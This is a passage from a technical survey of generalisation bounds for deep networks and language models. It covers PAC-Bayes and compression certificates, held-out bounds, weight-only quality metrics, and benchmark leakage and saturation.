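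| Gastpar and colleagues, first theorem | A formula based on the data, function and class that is tight for every algorithm and distribution | A formula that is tight for some combinations and loose for others |
| Gastpar and colleagues, second theorem | A formula that also uses the algorithm and is tight for every distribution, if the algorithm learns some of the rules well | A formula that is tight for stated distributions |

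None of the results excludes a valid and tight bound for one trained network on one source of data, such as the held-out bound.

### Defences of uniform bounds

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that a uniform bound can fail for the learned function, and apply it to a simpler stand-in instead. They call the stand-in a *surrogate*. The generalisation gap of the learned function $h$ is then the sum of three parts:

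- the test error of $h$ minus that of the surrogate;
- the generalisation gap of the surrogate, which a uniform bound can limit;
- the training error of the surrogate minus that of $h$.

The demonstration of this method uses inputs made of bits. The learned classifier gets a new input wrong only if the training set contains that input with every bit flipped but not the input itself. Such mistakes are extremely rare, but flipping every bit of all the training inputs produces a bad sample much like $S'$, so a uniform bound fails. The surrogate discards the first $k$ bits of each training input and averages over random replacements. This reduces the error on the bad sample to roughly $2^{-k}$ and hardly changes the error on training or new data. With 1,000 training inputs of 100 bits each, discarding 20 bits from each limits the original classifier's expected gap to about 1.4 percentage points.

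The method depends on finding a good surrogate. Negrea and colleagues find one for the bit example and for linear regression, where the surrogate trains on labels without noise. For a deep network, nobody knows in advance which details of the data the surrogate should not depend on.

*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) keeps the learned function but restricts the bound to functions with zero error on the training set actually drawn. This avoids the original counterexample, because the classifier trained on $S$ has 100% error on $S'$ and is therefore excluded when $S'$ is the training set.

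They apply the idea to linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noisy labels. With high probability, every weight vector $w$ that fits the training data exactly and has length at most $B$ has a squared test error of at most about

$$\frac{B^2\,\mathbb E\|x\|^2}{m}$$

If the true weights are $w^*$ and the label noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the shortest weight vector that fits the data has length at most about $\|w^*\| + \sigma\sqrt{m/\mathbb E\|x\|^2}$. Substituting this for $B$ gives

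$$\left(\sigma + \|w^*\|\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb E\|x\|^2}{m}}\right)^2$$

Under suitable conditions on the inputs, the second term vanishes as the amount of data grows, and the bound approaches $\sigma^2$, the lowest error that any predictor could achieve. A uniform bound can therefore explain how a model fits noise exactly and still predicts well. The leading constant must be exact, because an extra factor of 2 would make the bound approach twice the lowest possible error.

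The proof relies on Gaussian inputs, although Koehler and colleagues know of no reason why the result should not hold more widely. The regression result also uses a precise limit on the length of the weights, because zero training error is not enough by itself. In the one-sided counterexample, the classifier trained on the opposite rule also fits $S$ perfectly.

### Bounds on the path of training

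Another way to shrink the class is to include only the weights that one training run visits on its own data. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, give a common template for many of these bounds. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest gap along the path is at most roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{C + I + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

Here $C$ measures the geometric complexity of the path and $I$ measures how strongly the path depends on the particular training set. The original counterexample does not apply directly, because it tests a function learned from one sample on a different sample. But the path is chosen using the data, so the bound must include $I$ to account for that choice.

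Early versions used a fractal dimension for $C$. But a real training run visits a finite number of points, and any finite set has dimension zero. *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues, 2024) uses quantities that work for finite sets. One is computed from the shortest tree connecting all the visited weights, by raising the length of each branch to a chosen power and adding up the results. Its value is low when the path stays in tight clusters. Another, positive magnitude, is roughly the number of points that remain distinct at a given scale.

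These quantities tracked the generalisation gap better than earlier fractal measures did in experiments with vision transformers and graph networks. But the experiments compared only the complexity measures and left out $I$. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) also notes that such bounds differ in $C$ but all include an information term. Leroux and colleagues describe this term as essentially intractable for stochastic gradient descent and Adam, the usual training algorithms. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the term is infinite because the final weights are an exact function of the continuous noise in the training data.

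The newest bounds in the survey replace $I$ with a *stability* assumption, which limits how much the losses along the path can change when someone replaces a few training examples. Let $\beta$ be the limit for one replacement. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound on the expected largest gap is $\beta^{1/3}$ times 4 plus a term for the complexity of the path. If $\beta$ were as small as 1/50,000 for a training set of 50,000 images, the bound would still be about 11 percentage points before counting any complexity. Leroux and colleagues call this the only known route when nobody can control $I$, but someone must still establish $\beta$ for the training algorithm in use.

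## Certifying one trained network

A bound can hold for every function in a class and still give each function its own limit. The method is to divide the accepted chance of failure, $\delta$, unequally. Before seeing the data, someone gives every function $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and lets the bound for $h$ fail with probability $\delta P(h)$. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $h$ at once,

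$$\text{test error}(h) \le \text{training error}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac1\delta}{2m}}$$

If all functions have the same weight, $\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}$ equals $\ln|\mathcal H|$ and the bound is essentially the finite-class bound. If the weights differ, the margin for the trained network depends only on its own weight, however many other functions the class contains. Statisticians call $P$ a *prior*. The bound holds for any prior chosen without using the $m$ training examples, but it is only useful if the prior gives a large weight to the function that training finds.

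### Short descriptions

An obvious prior favours functions with short descriptions. Fix a code in advance, and let $C(h)$ be the size in bits of a file that reproduces $h$. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* uses a prior for which

$$\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} \le C(h)\ln 2 + 2\ln C(h)$$

The last term is tiny for a large file. On ImageNet, a margin of 10 percentage points still requires a file of about 4.6 kilobytes, but now only the trained network has to fit into it, however complicated the other functions are.

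Any file that can be decompressed into a network gives a valid bound for that network, and a better compression method gives a smaller one. The bound doesn't require the shortest possible description, which no algorithm can find for every function. The guarantee applies to the decompressed network, whose answers may differ from the original's.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds replace rounding with noise. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) After training, someone chooses a distribution $Q$ over networks, for instance the trained weights plus Gaussian noise. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the standard inequality, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $Q$ at once:

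$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[\text{test error}(h)] \le \mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[\text{training error}(h)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}}{2m}}$$

- $\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}$ is an average over networks drawn from $Q$. The bound therefore covers a randomised classifier, which draws a new network for each prediction.
- $P$ is the prior, fixed before seeing the $m$ examples. $Q$ may depend on them.
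- $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\big[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\big]$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $Q$ has moved from the prior.

If $Q$ puts all its probability on one function $h$ from a countable list, the divergence is $\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}$, the same term as before. With continuous weights, concentrating $Q$ on one exact setting would make the divergence infinite, so the noise is needed to keep it finite.

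Suppose the prior for one weight is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $Q$ is Gaussian with mean $w$ and standard deviation $s$. That weight contributes

$$\ln\frac{\sigma}{s} + \frac{s^2 + w^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac12$$

For $w = \sigma$ and $s = \sigma/16$, this is about 2.8, or 4 bits after dividing by $\ln 2$, which is the number of bits needed to store a weight with 16 possible values. If the network still works with noise as large as $\sigma$, the same weight adds only 0.7 bits. A network that tolerates a lot of noise in its weights therefore has a small bound, even if it has many weights.

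In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used this approach to obtain the first non-vacuous bound for a deep network. They searched for a $Q$ that minimised the bound.

Later work often trains the prior too, using data held back from the bound calculation. This gives much tighter bounds but changes their meaning. Bazinet and colleagues trained a network on 60% or 70% of their CIFAR10 training images, used it as the centre of the prior, and calculated the bound on the rest. The randomised network had a test error of 11.3%, and the bound was 14.0%. The divergence from the prior was only 1.6, or about 2 bits for the entire network, so training after the prior was set changed almost nothing and the remaining images effectively served as a held-out set.

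### Language models: certifying documents

This recipe needs three changes to work for a language model, because the usual loss has no upper limit, the tokens depend on each other, and the model file is very large. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* addresses all three problems for GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, using a web corpus of about 9 billion tokens.

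The loss is the usual one averaged over a document's tokens, with logarithms to base 2 so that its unit is the bit. To limit it, the method mixes the model's predictions with random guessing. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a mixing share $\alpha$,

$$p_{\text{smoothed}} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{model}} + \frac{\alpha}{V}$$

Every token now has a probability of at least $\alpha/V$, so the loss can vary by at most $\Delta = \log_2\big(1 + (1-\alpha)V/\alpha\big)$ bits. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and $\alpha = 0.1$, $\Delta$ is about 19 bits. The bound multiplies the square-root margin by $\Delta$. A larger $\alpha$ reduces $\Delta$ but makes the predictions worse, so the method searches for the best compromise.

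Each whole document counts as one example, so the compression has to be extreme. The method, called SubLoRA, builds it into training:

1. Generate random starting weights and a random projection from a seed. Anyone with the seed can regenerate both, so they take up almost no space.
2. Train only a short vector. The projection expands it into pairs of thin matrices, and the product of each pair is the change to one of the model's weight matrices.
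3. Round the entries of the vector to a few levels, and store them in a code that uses fewer bits for common values.

The resulting model has a certificate of 12.12 bits per token, against 15.62 for random guessing. This guarantees that the model gives the correct token a typical (geometric mean) probability of at least about 1 in 4,500, compared with 1 in 50,000 for guessing. Its measured validation loss is 10.53 bits, or 1 in 1,500, and it often writes ungrammatical text. Ordinary training of the same design gives a validation loss of 4.35 bits, or 1 in 20, but a vacuous certificate of 70.76 bits.

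A held-out set would give a much better guarantee. If the 4.35 bits came from 10,000 independent held-out documents, smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ would add at most 0.15 bits, and Hoeffding's margin would add about 0.26. The guarantee for the ordinary model with smoothed predictions would then be about 4.8 bits.

### Language models: certifying tokens

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, count tokens instead of documents. At each position in the text, they take the expected loss on the next token given everything before it, and subtract the loss on the token that actually came next. The tokens depend on each other, but this difference averages zero whatever came before, so the differences form a *martingale difference sequence*. For such a sequence, Azuma's inequality gives nearly the same margin as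 Hoeffding's inequality gives for independent examples. The $m$ in the formula can then be the number of tokens.

With billions or trillions of examples, much milder compression is enough. Lotfi and colleagues took published models, rounded their weights after training, compressed the files, and put the compressed sizes into the bound. Models compressed this way can still write well. For the LLaMA2 family, they used versions with 2 bits per weight and evaluated them on Amber, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

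| Certified model | Examples | Certificate, bits per token | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, trained with SubLoRA | documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small, rounded after training | tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Medium, rounded | tokens | 8.50 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Large, rounded | tokens | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 2 bits per weight | tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-13B, 2 bits per weight | tokens | 4.51 | 14.97 |
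| LLaMA2-70B, 2 bits per weight | tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The certificates get worse as the models grow, although the larger models fit the text better. At 2 bits per weight, the square root in the bound is about 0.06 for the 7-billion-weight model and 0.20 for the 70-billion-weight one. With a loss range of 18 bits, this term adds about 1.1 bits to the bound for the smaller model and 3.6 bits for the larger. The larger model's better fit reduces the loss by far less than this difference of about 2.5 bits.

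The guarantee also covers only the contexts in the evaluated text. It limits the average loss if someone redrew the next token after each of them. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens can plausibly follow the same context, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model could not do well by repeating the tokens it saw. That is reasonable, but the guarantee is still weaker than a guarantee of low loss on new documents.

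Antibody design suits this guarantee better, because biologists start from a known sequence and propose changes to it. A model with 94 million weights, trained on antibody sequences, has a certificate of 1.62 bits, compared with 4.86 for random guessing.

Nobody outside Meta knows exactly what text the LLaMA2 models were trained on. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the bounds are valid whether or not it included Amber. But if it did not, Amber was held-out data, and the penalty for the size of the file was unnecessary.

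### Language models: using the variance

Azuma's inequality depends on the largest possible range of the loss, which is far wider than the variation in a good model's losses. Finzi and colleagues replace it with a version of Freedman's inequality, which takes the actual variation into account. For a model with $N$ weights stored at $b$ bits each and $D$ training tokens, let

$$\mathcal C \approx \frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2$$

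With losses in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits), the smoothed and rounded model satisfies

$$\text{test loss} \le \text{training loss} + \mathcal C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C} + \sqrt{2\mathcal C} + \text{rounding loss}$$

"Test loss" here again means the expected loss in the training contexts, and "training loss" means the original model's training loss. The symbol $\Sigma$ measures how much the losses vary around the values the model would predict. Smoothing adds the term $\sqrt{2\mathcal C}$. The loss of random guessing, $\ln V$, now multiplies $\mathcal C$ instead of $\sqrt{\mathcal C}$, which makes that term smaller whenever $\mathcal C$ is well below 1.

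For a vocabulary of 50,000, 3 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, $\mathcal C$ is about 0.1. The four added terms are then roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, for a total of 1.8 nats. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the bound allows the test loss to be almost twice as high. The actual gap between training and test loss is extremely small when a model sees its data only once or a few times.

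Finzi and colleagues focus more on how the bound changes with model size than on its value. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, using checkpoints trained on about 20 tokens per weight. As the models grew, their losses varied less and rounding did less damage, so the bound improved. The largest term, $\mathcal C\ln V$, stays constant if the number of bits per weight does. To shrink it, Finzi and colleagues instead base description length on how much information the model takes in during training, which grows more slowly than the number of weights.

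### Unmodified networks

All the language-model certificates above apply to a rounded or otherwise simplified model. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to certify the original.

Bazinet and colleagues do it through a simpler network, the surrogate, that already has a certificate. If the original network makes a mistake, then either the surrogate makes one too or the two networks disagree, so

$$\text{test error of original} \le \text{test error of surrogate} + \text{rate of disagreement}$$

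Measuring disagreement takes new inputs but no labels. On MNIST, the best certificate was 1.8% for a network with a test error of 0.5%. On CIFAR10, it was 17.4% for a network with a test error of 5.8%. Both came from surrogates trained on a random subset of the labelled data and certified on the rest with an ordinary held-out bound. The original network could still train on all the labelled data, which is an advantage over holding some of it out. On CIFAR10, surrogates certified by compression gave 35.1%, and those certified by PAC-Bayes gave 28.1%.

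The inequality is loose when the original is much better than the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate gets 10% of images wrong and the original gets every image right. The networks disagree on that same 10%, so the bound is 20% even though the original's true error is zero.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report much more impressive results, with bounds for 30 published ImageNet networks of up to about 600 million weights. One of them, a large vision transformer, has a validation error of 20.3% and a bound of 30.0%. The method divides the input space into 200 regions and counts how many of the $m$ training photographs fall into each. The bound is the training error plus a term calculated from those counts. The best version takes the centres of the regions from the ImageNet validation photographs.

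The added term does not depend on the network, and for those regions it is about 26.5 percentage points. The theorem assumes only independent examples and a bounded loss, and it allows the network to depend on the training set. Zhang and colleagues trained Inception v3 on the same photographs with random labels, and it reached a training error of 4.8% and a test error of 99.9%. The formula would limit the test error to about 31%, so the theorem cannot be correct as stated.

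The proof appears to go wrong where it replaces the trained network with a fixed one and then averages over the possibilities. Once the network is known, its training photographs are no longer a fresh sample, which is also why Hoeffding's inequality can't be used on training data. The argument would work if the network were independent of the photographs, but Hoeffding's inequality would then give a margin of only 0.1 points. Without a valid proof, the 30% figure is not a certificate, even though it happens to be above the measured error.

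Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, return to stability, the sensitivity of training to replaced examples. Earlier bounds had to assume a limit on it. Here software verifies one, using a technique called Abstract Gradient Training:

1. Follow the training run with an interval for every weight, wide enough to contain all the values that training could produce if someone replaced any $k$ examples.
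2. Use the intervals to limit how much the loss can change.
3. Repeat for a few values of $k$, multiply each limit by $e^{-k/\sqrt m}$ so that distant datasets matter less, and take the largest result.
4. Multiply by about 3.9, for 95% confidence, to get from the observed training set to the average over all training sets.

The result bounds the *expected* gap, averaged over possible training sets, rather than the gap of the particular network being certified. It also requires the training data and full control over the training procedure, so it cannot be applied to a downloaded model. The intervals widen with each layer and each training step. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested the method on small networks and on classifiers trained on top of larger frozen models, including Gemma and Llama. Their bounds were orders of magnitude smaller than other valid stability bounds, but the method is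 still far from covering the training of a whole language model.

### Prompts and internal features

A short description is much easier to find when practitioners adjust only the prompt. The language model stays fixed, so the class consists of all possible prompts, and another language model can supply the prior by assigning each prompt a probability. Akinwande and colleagues (2023) used this method on image tasks with plenty of data and obtained bounds within a few percentage points of the test error.

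*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) computes certificates for prompts using 150 to 300 examples from a hate-speech classification task. Madras and colleagues improved the prior by first telling the language model what the prompt was for. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" then had a complexity term of 17.4 nats, a test error of 11.2% and a certified upper bound on error of 46.8%, at 90% confidence. A long, detailed prompt chosen for accuracy alone had a complexity term of 83.3 nats and a vacuous bound. Its training error was the lowest of all, at 8.7%, but its test error was 14.1%. These results match the theory's prediction, though the differences in test error were within the statistical uncertainty. Madras and colleagues say the bound is not necessarily low enough to be useful.

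The guarantee also assumes that the fixed model never saw the labelled examples. This is hard to verify because the dataset is public and the model was Gemini 2.0 Flash. A held-out estimate on the same dataset would have the same weakness.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) bases the complexity penalty on a model's internal activity. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites this activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The penalty depends on how many features the model uses rather than how many weights it has. With 70,000 held-out text sequences, the certificate for GPT-2 Small is 14.84 bits, slightly below the 15.62 bits for random guessing. For Gemma-2B, it is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for random guessing.

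But the model and the autoencoder are both fixed before anyone looks at those sequences, so the penalty is only for choosing the features. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the model would give a smaller bound, but they defend theirs as an explanation in terms of the model's features. Most of the penalty is also an artefact of a loose approximation in the formula. GPT-2 Small used 24,399 of the 24,576 features, and there are far fewer ways to leave out 177 features than that approximation gives. An exact count would cut the penalty from about 7 bits to 1.4.

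The next table compares these certificates with ordinary held-out bounds at the same confidence level. For CIFAR10, the held-out bound assumes that the roughly 9,000 images used to measure disagreement have labels. For the prompt, it assumes that someone sets aside 80 of the 160 examples and finds an equally good prompt with the other 80.

| Source and network | Certificate | Held-out bound |
|---|---|---|
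| Bazinet and colleagues, CIFAR10 network | 17.4% | 7.6% |
| Than and Phan, vision transformer | 30.0% (not valid as stated) | 20.9% |
| Madras and colleagues, best prompt | 46.8% | about 25% |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, GPT-2 Small | 14.84 bits | below 8 bits |

The held-out bound is lower in every row. Of these methods, only the disagreement bound has an advantage over a held-out set, because it works when new inputs are plentiful but new labels are scarce.

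### Wilson's case for compression bounds

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that a loose certificate might still explain why networks generalise. In Wilson's account, a learner can use a very flexible class of functions without overfitting if it has a *soft inductive bias*, meaning a preference for simpler functions among those that fit the data. For example, a high-degree polynomial can generalise well if training penalises the higher powers more heavily. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds describe this situation because they depend on how simple the learned function is. Wilson concludes that the success of very large networks fits theory that has existed for decades. Wilson also co-authored all three papers on language-model bounds discussed above.

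Unlike VC dimension, the compression bound can distinguish a network trained on true labels from one trained on random labels. Reproducing 50,000 random labels in ten categories takes about 166,000 bits on average, whatever the code. At that length, the bound's margin is 107 percentage points, which is vacuous, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing. True labels have patterns, and a network that has found them can have a much shorter description. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* reports a similar effect in text, where shuffling the words within each sequence before training made the bounds worse.

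In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, a compression bound can also certify a simpler version of the classifier. The original contains a copy of the noise in its training data, which takes a lot of space to describe. Removing this copy leaves a classifier that does just as well on new data and has a short description if the signal has few coordinates.

The explanation also starts to weaken here, because someone still has to show that the simplified network behaves like the original. For the document-level GPT-2 it clearly does not, since the certified model has a validation loss of 10.53 bits and the ordinary one 4.35. The bound therefore explains the generalisation of a model that performs too poorly to be useful. The rounded models in the token-level work match their originals much more closely.

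The evidence on whether larger networks get better certificates is mixed. Wilson's account predicts that larger networks can find simpler solutions. With SubLoRA, the four larger GPT-2 models, of 354 to 849 million weights, had slightly better certificates than the smallest, between 11.95 and 12.10 bits compared with 12.12. With simple rounding, the order reversed, and LLaMA2-70B did much worse than LLaMA2-7B. Rounding is probably a poor way to find short descriptions. If so, the bound depends on the quality of the compression method at least as much as on the quality of the network.

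Another result suggests that these certificates account for little of a language model's ability. Lotfi and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with different context lengths. The certificate was 7.9 bits with four tokens of context and 7.6 bits with 1,024. Both are far better than the 22.4 bits reached by a table of word-sequence frequencies with four tokens of context. Still, a model limited to four tokens, too few to cover most sentences, can achieve almost everything the bound certifies.

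The biggest gap in Wilson's case is that a compression bound does not explain why training finds a compressible function that fits the data. It shows only that such a function will generalise if training finds one. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* says it is unclear how larger models become more compressible. Wilson is right that a large number of weights does not contradict learning theory, but the numerical results so far do not establish the stronger claim that existing bounds explain the performance of particular networks.

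### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate limits one kind of error on one source of data. For a language model that error is usually next-token loss, while users care about translations, answers or working code. To connect the two, Lotfi and colleagues estimated the quantity that their theorem limits for four sizes of GPT-2, and found a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. But four models from one family are a small sample, and the correlation was with the estimated quantity rather than its bound. The certificates for GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large get worse as accuracy improves. The chat versions of LLaMA2 also have worse certificates than the base models, because training for dialogue made them worse at predicting ordinary web text.

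Every theorem in this section assumes that new data come from the same source as the data used to compute the bound. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the certificate for its image classifier does not cover the new scans. With the disagreement bound, the hospital could update the rate of disagreement using unlabelled new scans, but it would need labels to find the surrogate's error on them.

Comparing two models is harder than certifying one. A network certified to have at most 30% error may still be better than one certified to have at most 20%, because its bound may be looser. To choose between them, a practitioner needs a limit on the difference in their errors. The errors of two classifiers can't differ by more than the share of inputs on which they give different answers, so measuring disagreement provides such a limit. Bazinet and colleagues used this to check versions of DistilBERT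 and GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned to classify product reviews and then rounded to 4 bits per weight. In the best cases, they guaranteed that rounding had raised the error by no more than about 2 percentage points. This guarantee required neither labels nor a useful certificate for either model.

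## What practitioners have to decide, and what data they have

Certificates suit people who need a guaranteed error rate. Most practitioners make more routine decisions, such as which downloaded model to use or when to stop training, and often lack the data a certificate requires. Some researchers have therefore looked for generalisation measures that anyone can compute from a model's weights.

### The case for metrics without test data

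Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, expect machine learning to divide into specialised groups, with some gathering data, others building models and others using them. The user of a pretrained model may then have neither its training data nor any test data, and may not know its loss function or training settings. When they began in 2018, only a handful of pretrained models were public. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, counted more than 1.9 million on the website Hugging Face.

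Most developers still disclose little about their training data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 language-model releases against a fixed list of criteria. For 27 releases, the developer had published the weights but little of the data or code. Twenty-three of these gave the size of the training data, one met the criterion for naming public datasets, and none gave enough information for an outsider to reconstruct the data. The other 14 releases, from more open projects, all gave enough information to do so. A user who needs the training data therefore has far fewer models to choose from.

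Martin and colleagues add that some tasks have no agreed test. Chatbot developers may measure how well a model predicts text, although what matters is how people judge its answers. A program that sorts customers into groups has no correct labels to check against. Where labels exist, whether a project goes ahead can depend on their cost.

Martin and Hinrichs also point out that companies in advertising, search and trading often have several models that look equally good, and that testing each one can be slow, expensive and risky for the business. Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are especially expensive. The 21,730 attempts by nine models in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) cost about $40,000. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one run of a leading model on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, can cost $2,829. A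 score computed from the weights would avoid such costs, but only for models whose developers release the weights.

Martin and Hinrichs worry about overfitting during fine-tuning because cheap methods such as LoRA, on which SubLoRA is based, let almost anyone adapt a large model to a small dataset, and damage from overfitting may go unnoticed. Martin's software, WeightWatcher, scores each layer separately. TWIML AI's interview with Martin, *Grokking, Generalization Collapse, and the Dynamics of Training Deep Neural Networks* (2025), presents the score as a way to tell whether a layer is underfit, overfit or well tuned. Other researchers have used such scores to decide how much of each layer to remove, which layers to fine-tune and when to stop training.

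These arguments establish a need for metrics without test data. They do not show that the weights contain the missing information.

### Ranking by gap or by test error

Many generalisation measures aim to predict the generalisation gap, but someone choosing a model wants the lowest test error. Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, explain why the two aims can conflict. Consider two models:

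| Model | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 8% | 6 points |
| B | 20% | 22% | 2 points |

A user who chose by a perfect ranking of the gaps would pick B, which makes almost three times as many mistakes as A on new data. Knowing the training errors as well would not be enough, because the user needs the size of each gap, which a ranking does not give. If A's gap were 25 points, the training errors and the order of the gaps would be unchanged, but A's test error would be 27% and B would be the better choice.

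Ranking models by generalisation gap gives the same order as ranking them by test error when all the models have the same training error. Image classifiers that fit their training data perfectly roughly meet this condition, and researchers have often used them to test generalisation measures. Language models usually have a training error well above zero, and Yang and colleagues found that measures that track the gap often misrank them by test error. When pretraining uses each text only once, every model's gap is close to zero, so the gap hardly distinguishes one model from another.

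Yang and colleagues compared 28 measures. Twelve need data and were designed to predict the generalisation gap. Two others need the weights from before training, which a downloaded model rarely includes. A user can compute the other 14 from the downloaded weights, and ten of those were designed to predict test error directly.

### Leaked and saturated test sets

Someone choosing a pretrained model usually starts with its published scores on benchmarks, which are public test sets. These scores are misleading if the test questions leaked into the training data. They are also of little use if the benchmark is *saturated*, meaning the best models' scores are too close to tell the models apart.

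*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured leakage in four pretrained language models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote its complete question and reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average score with the leaked items marked wrong.

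| Model | Leaked items in HumanEval, a programming benchmark | Average score | Score with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last, but it may not be the worst of the four, because it might have solved many of the leaked problems anyway. The count also misses anything that a model memorised but did not write out. The published scores therefore cannot establish the correct order.

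Controlled experiments show how much training on test questions can raise a score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned one copy of a model on about 15,000 clean examples and another on a slightly smaller set that included six benchmarks, each repeated three times. On those benchmarks, the clean copy averaged 42.5% and the contaminated copy 53.3%. Training on 1.2 million clean examples, 80 times as many, raised the average to 61.2%, so leakage gave more than half as large a gain as the extra data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test to the pretraining data of small models. Rewording the problems or changing the numbers eliminated the resulting gains.

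Benchmarks can also contain faulty questions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 programming tasks, chosen because an earlier model had often failed them. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. All three leading models that OpenAI tested could also reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Within eight months, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, broken tasks contributed at least 10 percentage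 points to the 80.3% pass rate.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) classified 29 of 60 language benchmarks as highly saturated. Its saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the expected sampling error. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Hiding the test questions did not seem to reduce saturation, though only four of the benchmarks had hidden questions.

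The figure of 29 depends on a cautious choice in the formula, which replaces the number of questions with its square root. Suppose the first and fifth models score 90% and 88% on 10,000 questions. The difference is about 4.5 times the ordinary standard error, so the benchmark separates them clearly. But the formula treats the 10,000 questions as 100, so it classifies the benchmark as highly saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of them kept the same saturation category out of the five.

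A new, private test set would avoid the leakage, so the problems with public benchmarks are at least as good a reason to collect labels as to use metrics that don't need them.

### Five decisions and four kinds of access

Which measurements are useful depends on what a practitioner has besides the model. The table lists what someone could try, whether or not it works well. *Target data* in the table means examples from the place where the practitioner will use the model, such as a particular hospital.

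| Decision | Weights only | Training data | Unlabelled target data | A few labelled target examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model? | Compare scores computed from the weights | Compare training errors and margins | Compare the models' confidence and disagreements | Compare errors |
| Which checkpoint? | Compare the same scores across checkpoints | Compare training losses | Compare confidence across checkpoints | Compare errors, allowing for the number of checkpoints |
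| When to stop? | Watch for a change in the scores | Watch the training loss | Watch how much the predictions still change | Stop when the error stops falling |
| Which layer is at fault? | Score each layer | Reset one layer at a time and measure training error | Reset one layer at a time and count changed predictions | Reset one layer at a time and measure the error |
| Whether to deploy? | No limit on the error is possible | Calculate a certificate, if the target data come from the same source | Estimate the error, under an assumption about how the data have changed | Calculate a held-out bound |

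Practitioners cannot justify deploying a network from its weights alone, because the weights contain no information about the target data. If two hospitals define a disease differently, the same network can have a low error at one and a high error at the other, while any score computed from its weights stays the same. Yang and colleagues accept that no data-free metric can track test error in every setting, and they expect such metrics to work only within certain groups of models, such as the checkpoints of one training run.

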